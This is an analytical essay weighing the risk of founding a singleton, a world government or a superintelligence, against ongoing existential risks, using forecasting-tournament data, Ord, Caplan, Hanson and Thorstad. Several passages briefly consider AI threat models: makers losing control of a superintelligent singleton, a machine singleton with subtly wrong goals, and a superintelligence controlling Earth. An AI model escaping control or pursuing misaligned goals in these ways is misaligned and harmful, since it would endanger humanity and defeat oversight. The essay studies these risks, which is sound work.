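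The participants gave separate forecasts for extinction and catastrophe. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with an economist who helped run the tournament, defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert thought a catastrophe 20% likely by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9%. The table gives their figures for extinction, which come closest to measuring existential catastrophe, next to Ord's.

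| Cause | Extinction by 2100, median superforecaster | Extinction by 2100, median expert | Existential catastrophe within 100 years, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |

The forecasts cover about 78 years, so the formula needs them converted to risks per century. A 6% risk over that time corresponds to 7.6% per century, and a 1% risk to 1.3%. Over ten centuries, these rates give p* values of 55% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. Excluding AI risk, the values fall to roughly 33% and 8%, which are approximate because medians for separate questions need not add up. The two groups' forecasts still lead to different conclusions about whether a founding with a 20% risk would be worth attempting.

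The tournament's extinction figures also leave out permanent tyranny and irreversible collapse, both of which Ord includes. If p includes the danger of permanent tyranny but m counts only extinction, the comparison is biased against the singleton, because independent states can become tyrannies too, and one of them may conquer the rest.

The groups were farthest apart on AI. Their estimates for nuclear war differed by fewer percentage points, but still by a factor of seven. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* attributes that gap largely to uncertainty about the effects of nuclear winter. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's estimates.

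Readers and participants suggested several explanations in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to alarming ideas. One participant spent about ninety minutes on a single pandemic forecast and had forgotten the reasoning behind it by the time comments came back.

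The wording of the questions may also affect the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute doubted that the effect was nearly as large among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. Even so, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that 5 of 157 participants put the chance of human extinction this century at exactly zero, which no evidence could justify.

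Results for the first questions arrived in 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared 38 of the forecasts with what had happened. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

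The experts' better record on AI is a weak reason to prefer their figures for extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending current trends, did at least as well as individual forecasters. Someone surprised by the speed of AI has a reason to revise b upwards, since the danger may arrive sooner, but has learned little about how dangerous the machines will be.

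### Other estimates of the ongoing hazard

The past gives much firmer evidence about natural dangers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in 500 million. The chance would have been 14% at 0.1% per century and 82% at Ord's 0.01%. The natural part of m is therefore very unlikely to be much above 0.1% per century.

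One might object that humans would find a long record of survival behind them even if they had been very lucky, because nobody could be alive to observe humanity's extinction. The fossil record of other species is less open to this objection. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which corresponds to an extinction risk of 0.01% per century. MichaelA adds that the record is evidence about extinction but not about permanent collapse or tyranny, and that most of it predates air travel and modern medicine, which have changed the risk from natural pandemics.

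Researchers can calculate the frequency of some natural dangers. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the Moon's history of impacts to put the risk from asteroids at one in 300 million per century. Ord's figure, one in a million, is 300 times higher, but both are far too small to affect p*.

The same article criticises Ord's larger figures, and its author accepts Ord's probabilities only as rankings. Probabilities can be useful for ranking dangers even if none of them matches a real frequency. But the formula for p* requires more than a ranking, because knowing that AI is more dangerous than nuclear war is not enough to determine whether a 20% gamble is worth taking.

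The largest entries in such a list may also be too high for a statistical reason. When people estimate many dangers with large errors, the highest-ranked ones tend to be those they overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The effect grows with the errors, so it affects speculative dangers more than well-studied ones such as asteroids. It would inflate m and b and make the gamble look better than it is, unless the estimate of p is similarly biased.

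Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, combined forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus with his own guesses. He found AI about as important as Ord had, but synthetic biology, climate change and "other" dangers only roughly a third as important. By 2024, Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were following a middle-to-low path and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees. For AI, he saw changes in both directions. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, but the largest companies in the world had begun to race one another.

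The Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year came instead from a decision about discounting. In 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern had to decide how much weight the British government's review of climate change should give to people in the distant future. He held that people should not count for less because they live later, and that the main reason to discount future welfare was the chance that humanity would no longer exist. His team used the 0.1% rate to represent that chance in their model, but did not derive it from any study of wars, diseases or asteroids.

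Ten years later, the Global Challenges Foundation quoted the rate in a report on catastrophic risks, and press coverage presented it as a finding. *The Atlantic* later corrected its article, explaining that it had mistaken a modelling assumption for a scholarly estimate. The rate is about thirty times the ongoing risk in Ord's list and gives a p* of 63% over a thousand years. It cannot be the natural rate, because *Homo sapiens* would then have had almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years. It may be right as a guess about human-made danger, but quoting it adds no evidence.

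### Estimating the establishment risk

Nobody has founded a singleton, so there is no record of past attempts from which to estimate p. The economist Bryan Caplan gave one of the few numerical estimates of its political part in a chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

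| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same technology under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The figures are personal judgements. Caplan defended giving them, arguing that explicit numbers make clear which of two dangers someone thinks is greater and force people to revise their opinions consistently when new evidence arrives. Like Bostrom, Caplan reasoned partly that competition with other states restrains bad governments. Caplan also feared that a government in control of genetic technology could breed a population too docile to resist.

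The important comparison for the singleton is between Caplan's 0.1% chance of a lasting world tyranny without political unification and his 25% chance with it, a 250-fold increase. He warned that people who want countries to unite against global threats should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He accepted that a small probability of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, but thought that history gave little support to people who believed they were in that position. On Econlib, he added that the danger was worth thinking about but that he had never lost sleep over it.

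Caplan's numbers do not fit easily with the rest of the chapter. If unification leads to tyranny 25% of the time, and the overall chance of tyranny is 5%, the chance of unification cannot exceed 20%. Yet Caplan also wrote that world government seemed likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. These claims could be consistent if countries can join a world government and still count as independent, but then the 25% is not quite the risk of a singleton.

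There are other reasons not to use 25% directly as p. It is the probability of tyranny in futures where only one country remains, and in some of those futures only one remains because a totalitarian state has conquered the others. A union by consent might be much safer. The figure also covers tyrannies that begin at any time in the next thousand years, whereas p includes only those that arise from the founding. If the 25% risk were spread evenly over the period, it would add about 2.8% per century to s and nothing to p. Finally, a tyranny that falls after a thousand years is not permanent, though this makes no difference over a thousand-year horizon.

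If the singleton is a superintelligence, p also has to include the chance that its makers lose control of it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites one survey in which experts gave an average probability of 18% to an existential catastrophe from human-level AI, and another in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. In the tournament, the median probability of extinction was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* found that combined estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. Respondents in one survey gave a higher probability to a narrower outcome than to a broader one that included it, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely.

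*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not base decisions on such forecasts at all. The paper is right that the figures cannot support fine distinctions, such as between a p of 15% and a p* of 19%. But any decision about a singleton involves a judgement of p, even if unstated, because refusing the gamble makes sense only if p is above p*. A tenfold uncertainty in p makes no difference to the decision if p* is 84% and every serious estimate is lower, but it matters if p* is between 3% and 20%, where careful sorting of Ord's risks often puts it.

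Tests of present AI models are not enough to estimate p, because a superintelligence would have abilities that these models lack. Even a well-founded low estimate of the danger from present models would not show that p is low.

Capture of the project by a narrow group and failed attempts that leave the world in ruins would also count towards p. Leaving them out for lack of figures, one could combine Ord's 10% for AI with Caplan's 25% for tyranny. If control of the machine and politics fail independently, p is 1 − (0.9 × 0.75), or 32.5%. The break-even risk is 58% if everything except AI recurs, 41% if engineered pandemics are the only large danger that recurs, and 20% if all the large dangers come once. So p is below the break-even risk in the first two cases and well above it in the third.

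## Risk that remains after a singleton is established

No real singleton would be perfectly safe, though break-even risks calculated from Ord's estimates usually assume that an established one is. A singleton's residual hazard s has two parts. The first is background risk that no world order could remove, such as radiation from a nearby exploding star. The second is the singleton's own rate of failure. Its values may drift over the centuries until it pursues goals its founders would have hated, its institutions may collapse from within, or it may make a fatal mistake that nobody outside it can correct, which is Bostrom's worry about having all the eggs in one basket.

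Let f be the background risk per year and g the singleton's own failure rate. Let a now be the removable hazard, the yearly risk that exists among rival powers and would end under a singleton. Then m = f + a and s = f + g.

### Why background risk sometimes cancels

Over a fixed horizon, both paths have to survive the same background risk. The two are equally good when

(1 − p)e^(−(f+g)T) = e^(−(f+a)T).

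Dividing both sides by e^(−fT) cancels f and leaves p* = 1 − e^(−(a−g)T). Suppose the removable hazard is 0.1% a year, the horizon is 1,000 years and the singleton never fails by its own fault. If the background risk f is one in a million a year, humanity has a 36.8% chance of surviving without a singleton and a 99.9% chance with one. If f is 0.1% a year, the chances are 13.5% without a singleton and 36.8% with one. The break-even risk is 63% in both cases.

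Background risk matters when the comparison adds up the value of all future years instead of asking who is alive at one date. Under a constant hazard, the expected number of years before catastrophe is one divided by the hazard. If every year is worth the same, the multipolar path is worth 1/(f + a) and a singleton that never fails by its own fault is worth 1/f. The gamble breaks even when (1 − p)/f = 1/(f + a), which gives p* = a/(f + a). A discount rate simply adds to the hazard on both paths, so the full formula is

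p* = a/(d + f + a).

The table applies it to a removable hazard of 0.1% a year, without discounting.

| Background risk per year | Expected years without a singleton | Expected years under an established singleton | p*, counting all future years | p* over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 999 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 909 | 10,000 | 91% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 63% |
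| 1% | 91 | 100 | 9% | 63% |

A background risk of f per year limits humanity's expected survival to 1/f years, however well a singleton governs. If that is only twice as long as humanity could expect to survive anyway, founding a singleton is a bad bet when the chance of disaster is more than one half. The fixed-horizon formula doesn't show this limit because it depends only on the ratio of the two chances of survival.

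Setting f at one in a million a year matches the lifespan of a typical mammal species. That is probably too high for natural dangers that nobody could prevent, since some natural dangers, such as asteroids, are preventable. But f may also include human-made dangers, such as a technology so easy to misuse that a laboratory accident or lone killer will eventually end civilisation under any government. Two people may therefore agree that the present hazard is 0.2% a year and still disagree about the gamble, because p* is above 99% if rivalry causes nearly all of that hazard, but 50% if half of it comes from the technology itself.

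### What a singleton could remove

Jebari and Adler give the most detailed argument that rivalry causes most of the danger, going through the main dangers one at a time. They define a world system of governance as any set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, has accepted authority to settle disputes, and makes cooperation much easier. This could be a world state with a monopoly on force or a union as loose as the European Union.

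| Danger | How rivalry contributes | What a world system would change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Great-power wars and arms races | Fewer wars, less arming |
| Severe global warming | Countries leave the cost to others, distrust each other and lack money | Taxes or sanctions on countries that hold back, savings on defence |
| AI | An arms race and weak global regulation | Less racing, common rules |
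| Biological weapons | Wars, arms races and weak regulation | Fewer wars, less arming, common rules |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | A poor joint response, and distrust that makes protective measures dangerous | A joint response, more trust |
| Pandemics | Local conflicts that spread disease, disinformation and hoarding of vaccines | Fewer conflicts, shared supplies and information |

The argument is strongest for weapons. Only a very large nuclear exchange could threaten human survival, and Jebari and Adler argue that only great powers are likely to fight one. They doubt that even a war between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals would cause an extinction-level nuclear winter, and they think terrorism and insurgency fall far short of threatening extinction. Great powers are also dangerous in peacetime. The Soviet Union built a programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised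 smallpox, and in 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax spores.

Most civil wars are too small to endanger humanity, which partly answers the objection that a world government would only turn wars between states into civil wars. That answer fails if rebels capture a large part of a global arsenal. If a singleton kept thousands of warheads, s would still include some of the nuclear risk.

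For other dangers, rivalry is one cause among several. Carl Sagan warned that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction, because it could also push asteroids towards Earth. Trust would solve that problem, but somebody would still have to build the system. Peace would also free up money from military budgets, which came to $2.4 trillion in 2023, but Jebari and Adler concede that a peaceful world might not spend the savings on safety.

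In the AI row, if creating a superintelligence is a one-time danger, a singleton that prevents an AI race lowers b, not m. It can do so only if people establish it before the race ends. A singleton that is itself a superintelligence arrives too late to prevent that race and could at most prevent later conflicts between machines.

Thorstad considered global unity in an earlier paper and thought it would help too little. He argued that governments neglect extinction because they care mainly about their own citizens. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have roughly twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as the US government has. Thorstad thought this change was too small to reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that unity would help mainly by changing the situation states face, since states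 that need not fear each other have less reason to arm, however much or little their leaders care about extinction.

That is a good reply, but the case for the gamble doesn't depend on it. Thorstad was asking whether the risk would fall far enough to make an enormously long future likely. If a twentyfold increase in incentive cut a removable hazard from 0.1% to 0.005% a year, p* over a thousand years would be 61%, compared with 63% if the hazard vanished. But nobody has shown that risk falls in proportion to incentive.

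If we use Ord's estimates and count engineered pandemics as an ongoing danger, p* over a thousand years is 31% for a singleton that removes all the ongoing risk, 28% for one that removes 90% of it, and 17% for one that removes half. Whether a singleton removes 90% or 100% of the old dangers therefore matters less than whether it introduces new ones. Jebari and Adler study only extinction, so their table leaves out a lasting world tyranny.

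### Hanson on collective suicide

The economist Robin Hanson has argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a world government would risk collective suicide. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand months in a row without such a mood. Hanson applies the same reasoning to a civilisation that hopes to last for trillions of years. The faster its moods and sanity change, the more periods it must survive, and under a world government one bad period could be enough to end it.

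One reader calculated a world government's chances of survival, assuming that it would have to stay in a suicidal mood for a whole year to destroy itself. If this happened as often as suicide does among individuals, at 13.42 per 100,000 a year, the government would have a 99.99% chance of surviving its first year and a 98.7% chance of surviving a century, but only a 26% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

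This calculation illustrates how a small rate compounds and what size of g would matter, but the suicide rate of individuals is not evidence about governments. If a singleton removed a hazard of 0.1% a year and itself had a failure rate of 13.42 per 100,000 a year, p* over a thousand years would fall only from 63% to 58%. If only the nuclear, environmental and natural dangers in Ord's list count as ongoing, they total about 3.2 per 100,000 a year. A singleton with the same failure rate would then be four times as dangerous as everything it removed, and founding it would be a mistake even if the founding could not fail. With engineered pandemics included, the ongoing total is about 37 per 100,000 a year, and the same failure rate lowers p* over a thousand years from 31% to 21%.

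Hanson's readers objected that governments do not flip at random between sanity and madness. They argued that a new public mood would have to last four years to win a majority in the American Congress, and that moods drift under various pressures instead of jumping to extremes. One reader noted that no suicidal cult had ever come close to taking over a country. Another asked why a world government would build the means to kill everyone, since it would have no enemy to deter.

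Others defended Hanson's argument, reasoning that a government needs weapons to enforce its orders, and that the close monitoring and control that would make it effective are also what anyone would need to kill everybody. History has some partial examples. Hitler, facing defeat, considered destroying much of Germany. In the 1850s, most of the Xhosa people of southern Africa slaughtered their cattle in obedience to a prophecy and suffered a terrible famine, but a minority refused to take part and their neighbours did not join in. A defender of Hanson can say that a world government would remove this protection, while a critic can say that the minority's refusal shows how hard it is to unite everyone in self-destruction.

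Whether a singleton would reduce the risk depends largely on whether several governments can already destroy humanity. If they can, humanity survives only while all of them stay sane, and a world government would cut the number of dangerous decision-makers to one. One reader made this argument about the American and Russian arsenals, while another pointed out that Hanson does not seem to believe that present governments have this power. If they don't, political division now protects humanity, and a singleton would remove that protection. Jebari and Adler's case depends on the assumption that governments do have this power, at least for wars between great powers.

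"Suicide" may also be too narrow a description of how a singleton would fail. A reader suggested including any irreversible dead end, such as control so rigid that no further growth is possible, and noted that leaders could enter one without realising it. That seems more likely than a deliberate decision to die, and it would be harder to notice.

### Rot and bad goals

Hanson describes this slower kind of failure in *Will World Government Rot?*, where he calls global governance a "single point of failure". Some systems decay while others renew themselves. Individual organisms age and die, but life as a whole accumulates innovations. Large computer programs grow so entangled that each change takes more work than the last, until somebody replaces them. Legal codes become more complex and resistant to change, although a ruler occasionally simplifies them, as Justinian did for Roman law. Industries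 with many competing firms keep innovating, while those with very few innovate much less.

In most of these cases, renewal comes when a new firm, program or species replaces one that has decayed. A singleton has no competitor to replace it, so it would have to reform itself. Hanson leaves open whether global institutions are more like a competitive industry or an ageing organism, and asks whether keeping them simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. The analogies suggest that g would rise as the singleton aged, but they don't provide a rate to use for g.

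Bad goals are a separate danger, because even an efficient government can pursue them. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets select the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks it might govern the world far better than existing systems could. But if its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it might prevent any rival from arising as the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Hanson also worries that a world government would forbid the settlement of other planets. A machine singleton that never changed its goals would avoid drift, but it would be just as dangerous if those goals were subtly wrong from the start.

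### A singleton that breaks up

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can defeat any threat to its supremacy, but it could lose that ability through decay or give it up deliberately. Hanson expects that a world government of any existing kind "probably wouldn't last long". In an older post on Overcoming Bias, he predicted that a first attempt would overpromise and would inspire little loyalty, because nations often unite against outside threats and a world government would have none. Its people might vow never to try again.

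A breakup need not be an existential catastrophe. It returns humanity to rivalry and the ongoing hazard m. Suppose a singleton breaks up at a constant rate c per year and otherwise faces the residual hazard s. It lasts 1/(s + c) years on average. The chance that it ends in a breakup and not in catastrophe is c/(s + c), and after a breakup humanity can expect another 1/m years. Adding the two stretches together gives

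(m + c)/(m(s + c))

expected years after a successful founding. The multipolar path gives 1/m. With no discounting and no baseline transition risk, the two paths are equally good when

p* = (m − s)/(m + c).

Suppose the annual existential risk is 0.1% under rivalry (m) and 0.01% under a singleton (s). Humanity can then expect to last 1,000 years under rivalry and 10,000 under a permanent singleton, so p*, the highest chance of catastrophe worth accepting in the gamble, is 90%. If the singleton also has a 0.1% chance of breaking up each year, it lasts 909 years on average, and the possible return to rivalry adds another 909. The total of 1,818 years is less than twice the 1,000 expected without the gamble, so p* falls to 45%.

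| Breakup rate c, per year | Average wait for a breakup | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 82% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 45% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 15% |
| 1% | 100 years | 8% |

The breakup rate affects p* in the same way as a discount rate, because both reduce the weight given to the singleton's later benefits. When breakups are frequent, p* is close to the hazard removed per year multiplied by the years of protection. Removing a hazard of 0.09% a year for a century justifies a risk of at most 8 or 9%, however long humanity might last afterwards.

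The formula assumes that a singleton's breakup is harmless. If one breakup in five ended in a catastrophic war, p* at a breakup rate of 0.1% a year would fall from 45% to 39%. The formula also assumes that rivalry after a breakup would be as dangerous as it was before the singleton. A collapsing world state might leave its successors with more powerful weapons and no experience of deterring one another.

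Impermanence also makes some failures less terrible. Suppose every failed founding led to a tyranny whose years were worth nothing, and that it too broke up at 0.1% a year and left humanity no worse off. A failed founding would still leave 909 expected good years after the tyranny fell. Since success is worth 1,818 years and refusing the gamble is worth 1,000, the gamble would be worth taking if the chance of tyranny were below 90%. The threshold is the same for a permanent singleton, because the breakup rate is the same for good and bad rule and cancels out.

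Strictly, such a tyranny would not count towards p. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes Ord as saying that a dystopia is an existential catastrophe only if entering it shuts off almost all of humanity's potential. If it leaves every chance of success open when it ends, it is a dark age. The article argues that most long-lasting tyrannies would be temporary in this way, so it puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than Caplan's 5%.

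The calculation fails if tyrannies last longer than good governments, and there are reasons to think they would. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), observed that foreign armies ended Hitler's rule, while the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Totalitarian rulers need successors who will not reform the system, but they must let them learn from the outside world or fall behind rivals. A world government would have no rivals and could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative. Hanson, like Bostrom, expected the lack of outside threats to help a harmful world government preserve itself. If the good singleton has a 0.1% chance of breaking up each year and the bad one lasts forever, p* goes back to 45%.

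History gives some evidence about how governments age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed pre-modern states with methods used to study the risk of death in ageing people. They found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so some states lasted for millennia. The study covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, said that droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they bring it down.

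If a singleton aged in the same way, a peaceful first century would make it look more durable than it was, and the constant rate c would be a fair approximation only after its second century. The study supports Hanson's suspicion that a lack of foreign enemies would not be enough to preserve a world state. But all of these states had neighbours, and some fell by conquest, which could not happen to a singleton. They also lacked modern surveillance. The findings are more relevant to c than to g, because the end of a kingdom is a much smaller event than the end of humanity.

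Jebari and Adler cite theorists who expect a world system to last. Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations want recognition as equals so strongly that any order that denies it will eventually break down, and that only a world state can guarantee it to everyone. Francis Fukuyama's account of liberal democracy suggests that a wholly democratic world would have little reason to rearm. Daniel Deudney favours an arrangement in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use the most destructive weapons. These theories concern a kind of government that has never existed, and they better explain why states might not want to leave than why institutions would not decay. Jebari and Adler claim only that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, would probably be survivable.

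Deudney's arrangement is meant to be stable as long as Earth is the only political power. Independent space colonies would lower the background risk f, because a disaster on one planet would no longer kill everyone, but they would also bring back rivalry and raise c. A singleton that forbade them would keep its supremacy but leave humanity exposed to every danger that can destroy a planet.

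## When the ongoing hazard falls, or its size is unknown

The break-even formulas so far hold the ongoing hazard m constant for the whole comparison, which may run for thousands of years. Many people who worry about existential risk expect the danger to peak and then fall, and even those who expect it to last do not know how large it is. Allowing for a falling or uncertain hazard usually lowers the break-even risk p*, often by a lot.

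### Adding up a changing hazard

When the hazard changes over time, a sum replaces the product mT. Add up the hazards of all the years in the comparison and call the total H. The chance of surviving all those years is e^(−H), so if a singleton would remove the whole of this danger,

p* = 1 − e^(−H).

A constant hazard adds the same amount to H every year, so H grows without limit and p* climbs towards 100%. If the hazard falls fast enough, H approaches a finite total and p* levels off.

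Suppose the risk is 10% this century and the hazard then halves every century. The total hazard over all time is twice the first century's, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe forever therefore equals its chance of surviving two centuries at the present rate, which is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so p* is 19%. A constant risk of 10% per century would give a p* of 65% over ten centuries and 99.997% over a hundred. The table shows how much p* depends on how fast the hazard falls.

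| Fall in the hazard each century | H, in centuries at the present rate | p* if this century's risk is 10% | p* if it is 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.997% | 99.999999% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 84% |
| 50% | 2 | 19% | 31% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11% | 18% |

Even if the hazard falls towards zero, its total over time, H, can grow without limit. This happens, though very slowly, if the hazard in the hundredth century is a hundredth of the present one, in the thousandth century a thousandth, and so on. With a 10% risk this century, p* would then be 42% over a hundred centuries and 78% over a million centuries.

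One-time risks go into the same sum, so a baseline transition risk b of 10% adds as much to H as a century at 10% risk. Any residual hazard under the singleton is subtracted from the total, which can reverse the comparison. Suppose the multipolar risk starts at 10% and halves as before, while the singleton has a constant 1% risk in every century. The multipolar world is then safer from the fifth century on. p* peaks at about 15% for a horizon of four centuries, falls to 10% for ten, and reaches zero after about 21. Anyone with a longer horizon should refuse this singleton even if its founding could not fail.

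### The time of perils

The best-known claim that the hazard will fall is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. The name comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds suddenly acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some limit what they do and survive, and the others perish. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the hypothesis as the belief that people are living through a "once-in-history" period. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines a case for prioritising existential risk over other causes that rests on this hypothesis.

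In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad explains why such a case needs it. He starts from a model of Ord's in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of catastrophe, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f times the value of one century, however high the per-century risk is. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century. If later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, the gain is larger, but it shrinks as the risk rises. When value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut is worth 4.5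 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 times if it is 0.2%. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to think that reducing it has astronomical value.

Thorstad also considers a permanent cut in risk, which is closer to what a singleton promises. If the risk is 20% per century, removing nine-tenths of it in every century adds 45 centuries to the expected future, raising it from 4 to 49. Thorstad calls values of this size modest beside the claims that others make for existential risk work. But p* for a singleton that did this would be 92%, so a gain that is small compared with billions of years can still justify a very dangerous founding.

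To represent the time of perils, Thorstad lets the risk stay at r for N centuries and then drop to a lower level r_l. The value of a safe future, V_safe, is v(1 − r_l)/r_l, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe.

The part before the plus sign is never worth more than the present century. The part after it is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, which can be very large. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of present value, for a 10% cut when r is 20%.

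| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk now is therefore extremely valuable only if the period of high risk is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger for a weekend and would have a long life afterward, so it makes sense to put great effort into surviving. The other is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

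### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

The pessimists attribute the risk to technology, which keeps advancing. Anyone who expects the risk to fall from 20% to 0.01% per century therefore needs to identify a cause strong enough to reduce it 2,000-fold.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow so quickly or how it would lower the risk so much. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad allows for a twentyfold gain from unity but thinks that would be far too small. As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters might well reject a government far more patient than they are.

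Aschenbrenner proposed an economic reason in 2020, in the original version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Some economists believe that pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once it is rich, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk, with part of the workforce producing goods to consume and the rest producing safety. In this model,

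hazard = constant × (consumption)^ε ÷ (safety output)^β,

where ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the danger and safety work lowers it. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the best policy moves workers into safety. Under suitable conditions, the hazard rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero, which makes H finite. But Aschenbrenner also found that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if the risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly yields less and less.

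Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but doubts that it works. The greatest dangers on the pessimists' lists, such as AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create new dangers, as asteroid deflection might. And the result depends on society choosing the best policy, although every country would prefer to have others pay for global safety.

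The later versions by Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answer the point about technology, because they start from dangers that technology creates. In the 2025 version, they argue that once any risky technology exists, standing still is not safe, and growth can reduce the total risk by bringing technological solutions sooner. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and may be high. The objection about policy remains, because the Kuznets curve in their model depends on a planner who becomes more willing to pay for safety. A single world authority would be much closer to that planner than rival governments would be, so this explanation of the fall in hazard is partly an argument for a singleton.

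Settling other planets would probably not end the danger soon. Thorstad agrees that it would nearly eliminate natural risk, but natural risk is a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. A superintelligence that controlled the Earth would be unlikely to leave a Martian colony alone, and people who could infect everyone on Earth could probably get the pathogen to Mars. Settlements in other star systems would have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for many millennia.

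The argument that matters most here is that AI could end the perils by putting civilisation "under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks". Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. When Harris summarised the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, one reader objected that Thorstad had refuted a straw man, because most people who believe in the time of perils rely on AI. Another reader thought a paper should keep to one subject and said it was unproven that a godlike AI would fix everything, but came to agree that the idea deserved more than a footnote. Even if all of Thorstad's objections succeed, they show only that the risk is unlikely to fall for the reasons he considers. That would strengthen the case for a singleton if a singleton could reduce the risk.

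Defenders of the hypothesis can also point out that natural risk has been very low for as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, so if the risk is high today, it rose recently. It may now stay high or fall again, and the claim that it will stay high for thousands of years needs an argument too. Nick Beckstead, whom Rendall quotes in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. These are good reasons not to dismiss the hypothesis, but they don't show what would cause the fall or how soon it would come.

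### How the hypothesis affects the gamble

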